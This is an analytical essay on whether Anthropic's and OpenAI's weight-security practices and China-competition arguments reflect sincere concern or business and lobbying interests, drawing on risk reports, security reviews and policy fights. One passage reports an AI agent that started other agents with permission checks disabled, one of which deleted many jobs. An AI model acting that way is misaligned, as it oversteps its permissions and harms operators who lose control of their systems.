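Anthropic's ASL-3 controls get in the way of its own engineers. Anthropic listed ten of these controls in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anyone who wants access to the weights needs a second employee's approval. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and employees' computers run only software the company has approved in advance. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive networks. RAND recommends a stricter, hardware version of this limit at SL4.

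Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it had not confirmed this. A company looking for a reason to put off the expense could have waited for clearer results. Its decision not to wait is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believes the safety argument, though the same controls protect its trade secrets.

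In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms in China or other countries where it does not sell Claude. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so losing $200 million would have meant losing about 4%. The ban does not protect the weights, but it suggests that Anthropic means what it says about China. The ban also benefited Anthropic by making distillation harder for Chinese competitors and by giving Amodei an argument during the dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 he cited the lost revenue as evidence that Anthropic had defended America's lead at its own expense.

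The 2026 delays are harder to explain as public relations. Anthropic told investors that better protection against theft had delayed the training of a new frontier model by more than a month. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the stricter controls it adopted around its Astra model. Frontier developers compete mainly on how soon they have the next model, so a company that only wanted to look careful could have given up something that mattered less to its business.

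OpenAI's other measures are less revealing. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that employees who worked on its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. It also reported that OpenAI tightened its security further after DeepSeek released R1. By November 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI was walling off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and had separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. These measures burden researchers by slowing down their conversations, but they mostly protect methods, which a spy can overhear, rather than model weights, which are stored in a file of several terabytes.

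Meta built its reputation in AI on publishing model weights, yet employees outside its Superintelligence Lab cannot enter the lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Commercial secrecy is evidently enough reason for a company to restrict access to its researchers, even if it does not fear the spread of dangerous models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired people from American intelligence and law enforcement. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. It also has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director, and former senator Roy Blunt.

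Companies probably hire people to investigate employees in order to catch spies, but a former senator on an advisory council is more likely to help the company deal with Washington. Salaries are also a small expense for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, so even the appointments that improve security are weaker evidence of conviction than delaying a model.

### Aschenbrenner's warning at OpenAI

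OpenAI may have taken Chinese espionage less seriously a few years ago. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on its safety staff, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal security memo the year before. In it he called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of weights and key methods "egregiously insufficient". After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist.

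OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document about safety and security with three outside researchers. He said the company had also told him that the memo was a major factor. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. It told the New York Times that it disagreed with his description of its security, including the 2023 break-in to its internal messages. It said it had dealt with the break-in and reported it to the board before he joined.

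The two accounts conflict over why Aschenbrenner lost his job, and outsiders cannot tell which is right. Nobody disputes that he warned about foreign theft. If he described the reply accurately, at least some managers found the national security argument embarrassing. But a remark from human resources does not establish what the chief executive believed, and Aschenbrenner had an obvious interest in presenting his dismissal as retaliation.

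Nakasone then joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, and in July Altman published his article linking weight security to competition with China. OpenAI's leaders may have come to share Aschenbrenner's concern, or they may have noticed that Washington cared about it. The company changed its conduct and its rhetoric at about the same time, so the order of events does little to show which explanation is right.

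### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic has published more detailed security promises than OpenAI, so outsiders can see when it changes them. It has mainly changed which thieves it promises to stop and what happens when a model becomes more dangerous.

| Change | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: states | ASL-3 security makes theft unlikely for non-state attackers and significantly expensive for states | The standard excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic |
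| May 2025: insiders | The standard covers employees, apart from highly sophisticated ones whom a state has compromised | It also excludes insiders who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it |
| February 2026: lists of controls | The policy sets goals and lists specific controls | The policy keeps the goals, and Anthropic may change the controls |
| February 2026: models that greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states | Security research and extensive logging, with roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the whole industry |

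The insider change took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic calls the people it excluded "sophisticated insiders", but it defines them by their access, regardless of skill. In the February 2026 report, they are insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

Anthropic's stated reason, that few employees could steal a model, may be correct, but it could have given that reason at any time. Making the change a week before the standard applied gave the impression that Anthropic had found it could not meet the earlier version and rewrote it. If it had missed the standard under the old wording, its policy would have been an obstacle to releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may also have realized what the insider rule required only when its engineers tried to implement it, as often happens with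 a new standard.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February 2026 changes. It had found the lists of required controls "overly rigid". It also pointed to the collective action problem and quoted RAND's judgment that the highest security level, SL5, was not yet possible. But ASL-4 was a promise about theft by states in general.

The old promise applied to a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, which is close to the threshold that Anthropic declared it had met in November 2026. Under that wording, Anthropic would probably have needed by then to have security that could stop state attackers, or to hold back its models until it did. The revised wording instead required research projects and better logs.

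In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expects AI companies to move a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model has crossed it if the model seems dangerous but hasn't. Anthropic did something like both in May 2025. It activated ASL-3 before it had proof of the danger, and it had made ASL-3 easier to satisfy the week before. Mowshowitz objects that a commitment is supposed to hold even when the company has come to think it foolish, and that people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons to think it foolish.

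### Does Anthropic meet the narrower standard?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their own cloud services, so Anthropic's weights run on machines that other companies manage. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. A critic argued in an online discussion that executives and data center managers at these partners could have the opportunity and motive to obtain the weights, and that Anthropic was therefore not meeting a standard that covers corporate espionage.

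The person who replied from Anthropic's side wrote that the company did seem highly protected against everyone the standard covers, including partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but are not authorized to use the weights. The writer added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone the standard excludes as a security incident. However, the writer had not followed all the details of how Anthropic checked its partners' controls, and was giving an impression rather than an official finding.

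The critic accepted that a partner might authorize someone to run the weights but not to copy or move them. The critic still thought that hundreds of people at other companies, or perhaps only tens, might count as "sophisticated insiders" and so fall outside the standard. Few readers of the safety policy would expect that phrase to cover a rival company's managers. The disagreement depends on how many partner employees have authorized access, which neither side knew.

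The exchange is weak evidence that Anthropic broke its promise, but it shows how little outsiders can check using the promise. Someone who works with the standard and someone who had read it closely disagreed about whom it was supposed to stop.

### The reviews of December 2026

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

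Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a serious objection, because a reviewer outside the company cannot see whether a control works or how many people have permission to bypass it. The reviews may have understated Anthropic's security by missing defenses the company keeps secret, but they may also have overstated it by missing unpatched machines and forgotten accounts.

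Anthropic's admissions about state attackers agree with the reviews. In February it wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders, or states with new attack techniques, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it again put both groups out of scope and added that no frontier developer could stop them. It also expected the job to get harder because it was renting computing power from more providers, some with less mature security than others, and because AI was improving attackers' skills faster than companies were improving their defenses.

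Anthropic and the reviewers could both be right about non-state attackers, although they appear to disagree. Anthropic says its weights have strong protection against most of these attackers, which sounds like SL3. But RAND's SL3 also covers employees with access, whom Anthropic removed from the scope of ASL-3 in May 2025. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

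A shortfall at SL3 is a particular problem for the safety argument, because SL3 is the level meant to protect against criminal groups and rogue employees, the thieves who matter most if the fear is a homemade biological weapon. Commentators treated the ratings mainly as a story about Chinese hackers, but SL3 was never meant to be enough against them.

Attackers with modest resources have got into both companies' systems in other ways. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which stayed accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic said that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and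 that nobody had accessed the weights. Neither case proves that an intruder could have stolen a model, but an attacker of the size that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop would have more people and money than either group.

The former officials the Financial Times interviewed wanted different things from the government. Anne Neuberger, who was deputy national security adviser and earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies' security spending did not match their statements about risk. They "should frankly be required to do a lot more", she said. The companies did not propose such a requirement in their March 2025 submissions. Rosen wanted the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, according to Mehta. Anthropic had asked for much the same that month, so at least one informed outsider thinks the request is sensible on its merits.

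### The attempt to isolate the network

Rosen also said that better security would require the companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more closely and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anthropic has been testing the most drastic of these steps, and its public notes on the work show how it weighs security against speed.

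On May 5, 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research on isolated networks from May 15 to September 30. It moved the people and resources to a broad program of smaller improvements, reasoning that an attacker will use the weakest point. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

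By October 19 the company was more positive. It had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and run real workloads there to find out how much productivity would be lost. It had also listed the controls it would need and started to put them in place, and it planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". But it had not built the matching physical security because it had prioritized other work, and it gave no figure for the lost productivity.

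The notes show that the company takes the problem seriously enough to spend engineers' time on it, but wants to know what solving it would take before it decides. Moving resources to ordinary weaknesses was probably right for the time being, since a locked-down network is of little use if an attacker can get in through a supplier.

Anthropic's timetable is harder to defend. The company thinks its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. But the target date for its main security goal is July 1, 2027, when it aims to have completed only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. By its forecast, the models that most need protection from states may exist several months before the planned protection, which would not stop every state.

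### Insincere, or afraid of falling behind?

A company may have weak security because it doubts its own warnings or because it fears falling behind, so we can infer little about its sincerity from weak security alone.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of insincere companies in a close race would have security no better than SL3, and so would 80% of sincere ones. Someone who starts with even odds and learns that a company's security is no better than SL3 should raise their estimate that it is insincere only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose that 40% of sincere companies would delay a new model by a month to protect its weights, but only 10% of insincere ones would. Learning of such a delay should raise the estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 80%. Whatever the exact figures, an act is the strongest evidence when one kind of company would do it far more often than the other.

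Easy precautions are therefore a better test than ones that would slow a company down. Fear of falling behind can explain why a company has not isolated its network, but not why it failed to log its staff's activity. The August Risk Report gives a bad example. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and the company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive machines.

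Carelessness of this kind is common in fast-growing companies and doesn't require bad faith, but it weakens the excuse that competition prevents better security. Still, Anthropic chose to publish the incident. Mowshowitz began as a skeptic of the Risk Reports and now thinks they reveal many alarming things that the company did not have to disclose. A company that cared only about appearances would have kept quiet. But Anthropic still decides what the reports include, and it withheld caveats about six of its ten main security controls without saying which six.

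A company's conduct when it has a comfortable lead would be even more informative. If fear of rivals is holding back its security, it should use part of that lead to catch up on security. Anthropic has promised to delay under some conditions of this kind, and its late-2026 delay is a start. If it were clearly ahead and still released models on schedule at SL3, it could no longer blame competition for its security shortfall.

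A company's position on compulsory standards also helps show whether it believes its own argument. A sincere company that fears being the only one to slow down should want a law that slows everyone equally and specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals go part of the way, but they do not set a required security level. OpenAI has also called for stronger standards across the industry. If Congress proposed to make SL4 compulsory by a certain date, with help from the intelligence agencies, a company that lobbied against the proposal would struggle to blame competitive pressure for its weaker security.

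Two kinds of private information would also help. One is the share of each company's budget spent on protecting weights, and how that share has changed as its warnings have grown stronger. Neuberger complains about spending, and neither company has responded with a figure. The other is what the leaders write to each other when they postpone a security control. If they worried about losing six weeks to a rival, that would support the sympathetic explanation, while if they dismissed the threat of theft, that would support the harsher one. Aschenbrenner's account is the closest public equivalent, but it is one man's description of OpenAI in 2023 and 2024.

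Anthropic could settle part of the question. It objects that RAND rated it from the outside, and it has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators who would get deeper access to its models and internal information. It could let those evaluators, or RAND, inspect how it protects its weights and publish the security level they find, leaving out details that would help a thief.

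## Is the China argument a way to win government support?

In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House for much more than help with security. OpenAI cited competition with China to justify nearly everything in its letter, including requests that any large technology company might make. Anthropic used the China argument mainly when it discussed export controls and stolen models. The idea that companies talk about China to win government support therefore fits OpenAI's letter better than Anthropic's, though both asked for things that would help their businesses.

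### What else the companies wanted

| Request | Company | Argument about foreign rivals | Likely effect on its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability protection and preemption of state rules | OpenAI | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | Lower legal costs and risks |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Cheaper data, fewer lawsuits |
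| Public finance and faster permits for infrastructure | OpenAI | Investors' money will otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects | Cheaper capital and electricity |
| Faster approval of AI products for federal use | OpenAI | China's government has ambitious plans to adopt AI | More sales |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Developers might otherwise move to authoritarian countries | More electricity |
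| AI tools wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video | Anthropic | None, apart from a general mention of national security | More sales |
| Tighter controls on chips | Anthropic | China could otherwise train and run powerful models | Weaker Chinese competitors |

If China had no AI industry, chip controls would lose most of their purpose. But OpenAI would still want protection from lawsuits, and Anthropic would still want electricity and federal customers. Citing China makes the companies' requests for protection, electricity and customers sound more urgent, but they would need these things anyway.

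Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. He proposed that companies in a voluntary federal partnership get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". His example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous September. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, so the White House could not have granted this request alone.

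Lehane wanted the government to defend fair use, the American copyright doctrine that allows some uses of protected work without permission. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not rely on fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". His argument leaves out the possibility that American companies could pay for the data. The same reasoning would also excuse them from any costly law that China does not enforce.

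OpenAI also wanted easier security checks for its own products. Federal approval of a cloud service took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for the commercial equivalent. Lehane suggested a faster route and possibly temporary waivers. To qualify for the faster route, a company might have to be incorporated in the United States, pass an outside test of its defenses and have its own model in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. The first two conditions have some connection to security, but the benchmark ranking has none and would favor developers like OpenAI over smaller suppliers.

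A few requests went against the companies' interests. Lehane suggested requiring AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power, which would cost OpenAI money. Anthropic supported mandatory tests if evidence of critical risks appeared, and export restrictions on certain weights, though both could have burdened its business.

Anthropic's requests on chips are harder to classify. It wanted the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, spend more on enforcement, and require anti-smuggling agreements before high-risk countries could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. Nvidia would bear much of the cost of these controls, while Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors. But Anthropic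 also asked for tighter rules while Google, which sells Claude through its cloud service, wanted looser ones.

Anthropic kept to this position even when it meant criticizing the administration. In July 2025 it praised the White House's new AI plan but, in the same statement, objected to the decision to allow H20 chip sales to China again. A company that only wanted the administration's goodwill would probably have left out the objection.

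### What they got

The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. The table compares Anthropic's eight security requests with the closest items in the plan, using the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Anthropic's request | Closest item in the plan |
|---|---|
| Channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share threats | A center for sharing AI security threats across critical infrastructure, and help for developers against hackers and insiders |
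| Joint monitoring of adversaries' abilities | Government evaluations of adversaries' AI systems |
| Foreign AI as a top intelligence priority | Agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier projects |
| Faster security clearances | None |
| Security standards for clusters that train and run models | Standards for high-security data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies |
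| Standards for confidential computing | None |
| Federal purchasing that rewards good security | None for weight security |
| A study of security for highly agentic models | Research on controlling AI systems and making them robust |

The overlap is greatest on intelligence, which the government would mostly handle itself. The item on protecting developers is one sentence long and doesn't specify what help they would get. The new data center standards would have to keep out the most capable states, but would apply to facilities for government use, not to every building where a company keeps its weights.

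The administration told agencies to buy large language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". It could have made good weight security a condition of purchase too, but chose not to. The plan mentions weights by name only in a passage on why researchers benefit from open models.

On the same day, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. This does not show that Anthropic caused them, because the White House had received more than 10,000 replies and intelligence officials already knew that foreign AI mattered.

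OpenAI got only part of what it wanted on state laws. The administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds, but also said it should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan did not address training on copyrighted work. Both companies could welcome its promises of faster data center permits and wider federal use of AI, but it did not set a 50-gigawatt target.

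The government's next large program on AI security focused more on models' ability to hack computers than on theft of the models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the order also called for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity and a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a model.

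Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing system. But four months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the government had not published the framework. If he is right, developers had acquired a practical duty that the law did not impose, which would be a bad outcome for a company that had talked about China to escape regulation.

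### The September accord

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026 gave developers a longer list of things to do. According to Mascellino, it has four layers. The companies should:

- monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
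- have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes any problems.

The duties Mascellino describes do not include protecting weights from theft. An auditor might still look at weight security, since a model that can get into other systems might also copy itself out. But a company could satisfy a narrow reading of the accord and still be easy for a foreign spy to steal from.

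In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for the controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards would follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies would aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

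The accord also has no penalties. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, even though she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work.

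Signing is weak evidence of a company's motives. A sincere company would sign because the controls are sensible, but a company seeking government support would also sign, because refusing the president would hurt it and breaking the promise would have few consequences. What companies let the auditors see will be better evidence, especially if a company limits their access to its weight security.

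### When asking for help is reasonable

Companies have a good reply to the charge that they are exploiting fear of China. If RAND is right that AI companies need the government's help against the most capable states, a company that really feared Chinese spies would ask for the intelligence and clearances that Anthropic requested. It would also ask for classified warnings about economic espionage, as OpenAI did.

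The reply does not cover the other requests. RAND's finding is not a reason to let companies train on copyrighted books or to shield them from state laws. It is a weak reason to help with electricity, because a developer that builds at home does not have to keep weights in a less secure country. It would be a stronger reason if the government required the data centers that received the power to be secure.

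The government can also combine help with duties, as the American government already does for defense contractors. A company that wants a facility clearance, which allows it to handle classified work, must accept federal security rules and inspections. Lehane asked for faster facility clearances for AI companies. However, the clearance rules protect the government's secrets, so a cleared company could still guard its own weights badly.

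### Would they accept binding duties?

A company that wanted only the government's support would welcome its help and resist its rules. The companies' positions on actual laws are therefore better evidence of their motives than their general statements in favor of regulation.

SB 1047 came closest to requiring the protections that the companies said they feared they lacked. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed reasonable protections against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, usually state-backed hackers. Developers would therefore have had to plan for foreign spies, though their defenses would not have had to be unbeatable.

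OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, it argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle national security questions about AI. Seven months later, in another letter, it used SB 1047 as its example of the state laws that the White House should protect companies from, and warned about Chinese theft of weights. OpenAI was thus asking for help against Chinese spies and for relief from state laws like SB 1047, which would have required it to defend itself against them.

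The bill also covered liability, emergency shutdowns and outside audits, so a company could oppose it without objecting to its security rules. It was also reasonable for OpenAI to prefer federal rules, because states have no spy agencies to share intelligence. But OpenAI did not ask the White House for a federal version of the bill's security rules. It proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership, and one benefit of joining was relief from the states' mandatory rules.

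Anthropic was more favorable but cautious. It first asked for changes, including much less power for the state to act against a company before any harm had occurred. With that change, a company that was careless in protecting its weights would have faced little risk of punishment until a theft led to disaster. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Anthropic thus gave lukewarm support to a binding law that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

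California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, but the law does not set a security level. Companies must report certain serious incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

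Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law mostly required what the company was already doing, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it, and the law bound its competitors as well. But the law also let the state fine developers for not following their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic turned its ASL-4 promise into an industry recommendation. It gave other reasons for the change, and there is no evidence that the law contributed to it.

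OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that arrangement, OpenAI could have chosen which set of rules applied to it, though it would still have had some duties.

The European code, published in July 2025, is the more demanding of those two alternatives. Under its safety and security chapter, developers are asked to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing was optional, but complying with the EU's AI Act is not, and following the code is a simpler way for companies to show that they comply. The signatures therefore show that these companies would accept written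 security duties, but not that they wanted them.

In 2026, the dispute in Washington was largely about who should make the rules. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft from early June that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. In July 2025, Anthropic had called for a single national standard that would require developers to report publicly on safety tests. But it opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government did not, and called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument". OpenAI had asked in a March 2025 letter for relief from state rules without any binding federal rules in return.

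Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for mandatory security programs suggest that it isn't only seeking government favors. But the proposals, like SB 53, don't require any particular level of security. A requirement to stop a named class of attacker, backed by fines, would cost developers much more, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked Congress for one.

### Money and influence

Both companies now spend much more on lobbying than they did when they wrote to the White House. The table combines figures from Fortune (2026) and Quartz (2026).

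| Federal lobbying | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it spent less than $3.53 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects. Its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

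Those subjects match both of Anthropic's arguments for weight security. But a lobbyist who lists "cybersecurity" may be asking for money, mandatory standards or no standards at all. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also gave it an unusual reason to spend more that year.

Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than Anthropic. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, though on many subjects besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders. If money alone decided what officials heard about AI, they could easily miss Anthropic's views on stolen weights.

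Lobbying is also cheap compared with what a company can gain or lose from policy. The revenue Anthropic expected to lose by refusing Chinese-owned customers was more than 25 times its 2025 lobbying budget. Accepting that loss is stronger evidence that Anthropic believes its China argument than the lobbying is that it uses the argument cynically.

Research on industry influence suggests looking beyond these budgets. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research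 in 10 and control of information in nine.

OpenAI's March 2025 letter looks like an attempt to set the agenda. An official who accepts that copyright and state liability laws are part of a race with China will judge them by whether they slow American companies, and may give less consideration to authors or to people whom AI has harmed. This could also hurt the security of model weights, since strict security slows companies down too.

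The study cannot show whether this worked. It collected experts' opinions but did not trace how particular laws changed, and it was done before the companies wrote to the White House. The number of experts who mentioned a method also doesn't show how powerful it is. The administration may have needed no persuading, because its own request for advice was already about American dominance. OpenAI may simply have told officials what they already believed and added its own requests.

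## Is it aimed at rivals that publish their weights?

A company that guards its weights because a thief could do terrible harm with them has to explain why a rival should be free to post equally capable weights online. Officials who accept that danger may well conclude that publishing is reckless. Customers who would have downloaded a free model would then have to buy access to a closed one, which is what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. On this view, the companies don't need to criticize open-weight models, because anyone who believes their warnings about theft will oppose publication anyway.

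Developers that keep their weights private have a lot to lose to open-weight models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, costs roughly a fifth as much as leading American models and performs within one percentage point of them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that more open models could reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins just as both prepare to sell shares.

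Neither company has publicly asked for a ban on open-weight models, but the mandatory tests that Anthropic wants could stop anyone from publishing the weights of the most capable models.

### The accusers and their interests

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation on October 14, 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Replying to a post by Jack Clark, he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. His complaint was about state laws and did not mention weight security. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory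 capture"*.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the accusation about open models a month later. Anthropic had just reported a Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude Code, and Senator Chris Murphy had responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes how he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors. The campaign would have been an odd reason to restrict open models, since the hackers had used a closed one. But it also illustrates the advantage of closed models, because Anthropic could watch the hackers and close their accounts, which Meta could not have done to someone running a downloaded copy of its Llama model.

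Both men have since gone further. LeCun said in 2026 that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In July 2026 Sacks said on his podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to the idea that Chinese open-weight models are tainted by stolen intellectual property. He said American startups, such as Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, build on these models and would stop if they feared legal trouble.

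The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist who, as Gizmodo points out, made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Cheap models help the startups that venture capitalists fund. LeCun worked for the American company best known for publishing its weights, though he was reportedly about to leave. Having such interests doesn't make either the accusation or Anthropic's warnings false.

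### Did they lobby for a ban?

The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which some rankings placed among the three best models in the world. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List the year before. Listing them on this trade blacklist would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now threatened sanctions as well. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* also mentions security warnings and an executive order on open models, both reportedly under discussion.

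The best evidence that the American companies wanted open-weight rivals banned comes from anonymous sources. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою*, relays an Axios report that the administration was considering a ban on K3 and other advanced Chinese models at the request of American frontier laboratories. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a source whom Axios described as close to the administration, and who said that leading laboratories "or their allies" lobbied every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models.

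If the source is right, at least one company has asked for something in private that it would not defend in public. But the source did not name the company, and "allies" could include investors or think tanks. Amodei's denial is more specific, because a single leaked letter could disprove his written claim that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models.

A ban would also have been a strange response to the offenses the government alleged. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that officials were complaining about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and a company can use both without publishing a model.

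On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signers acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. By August 2 the letter had 235 signers (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

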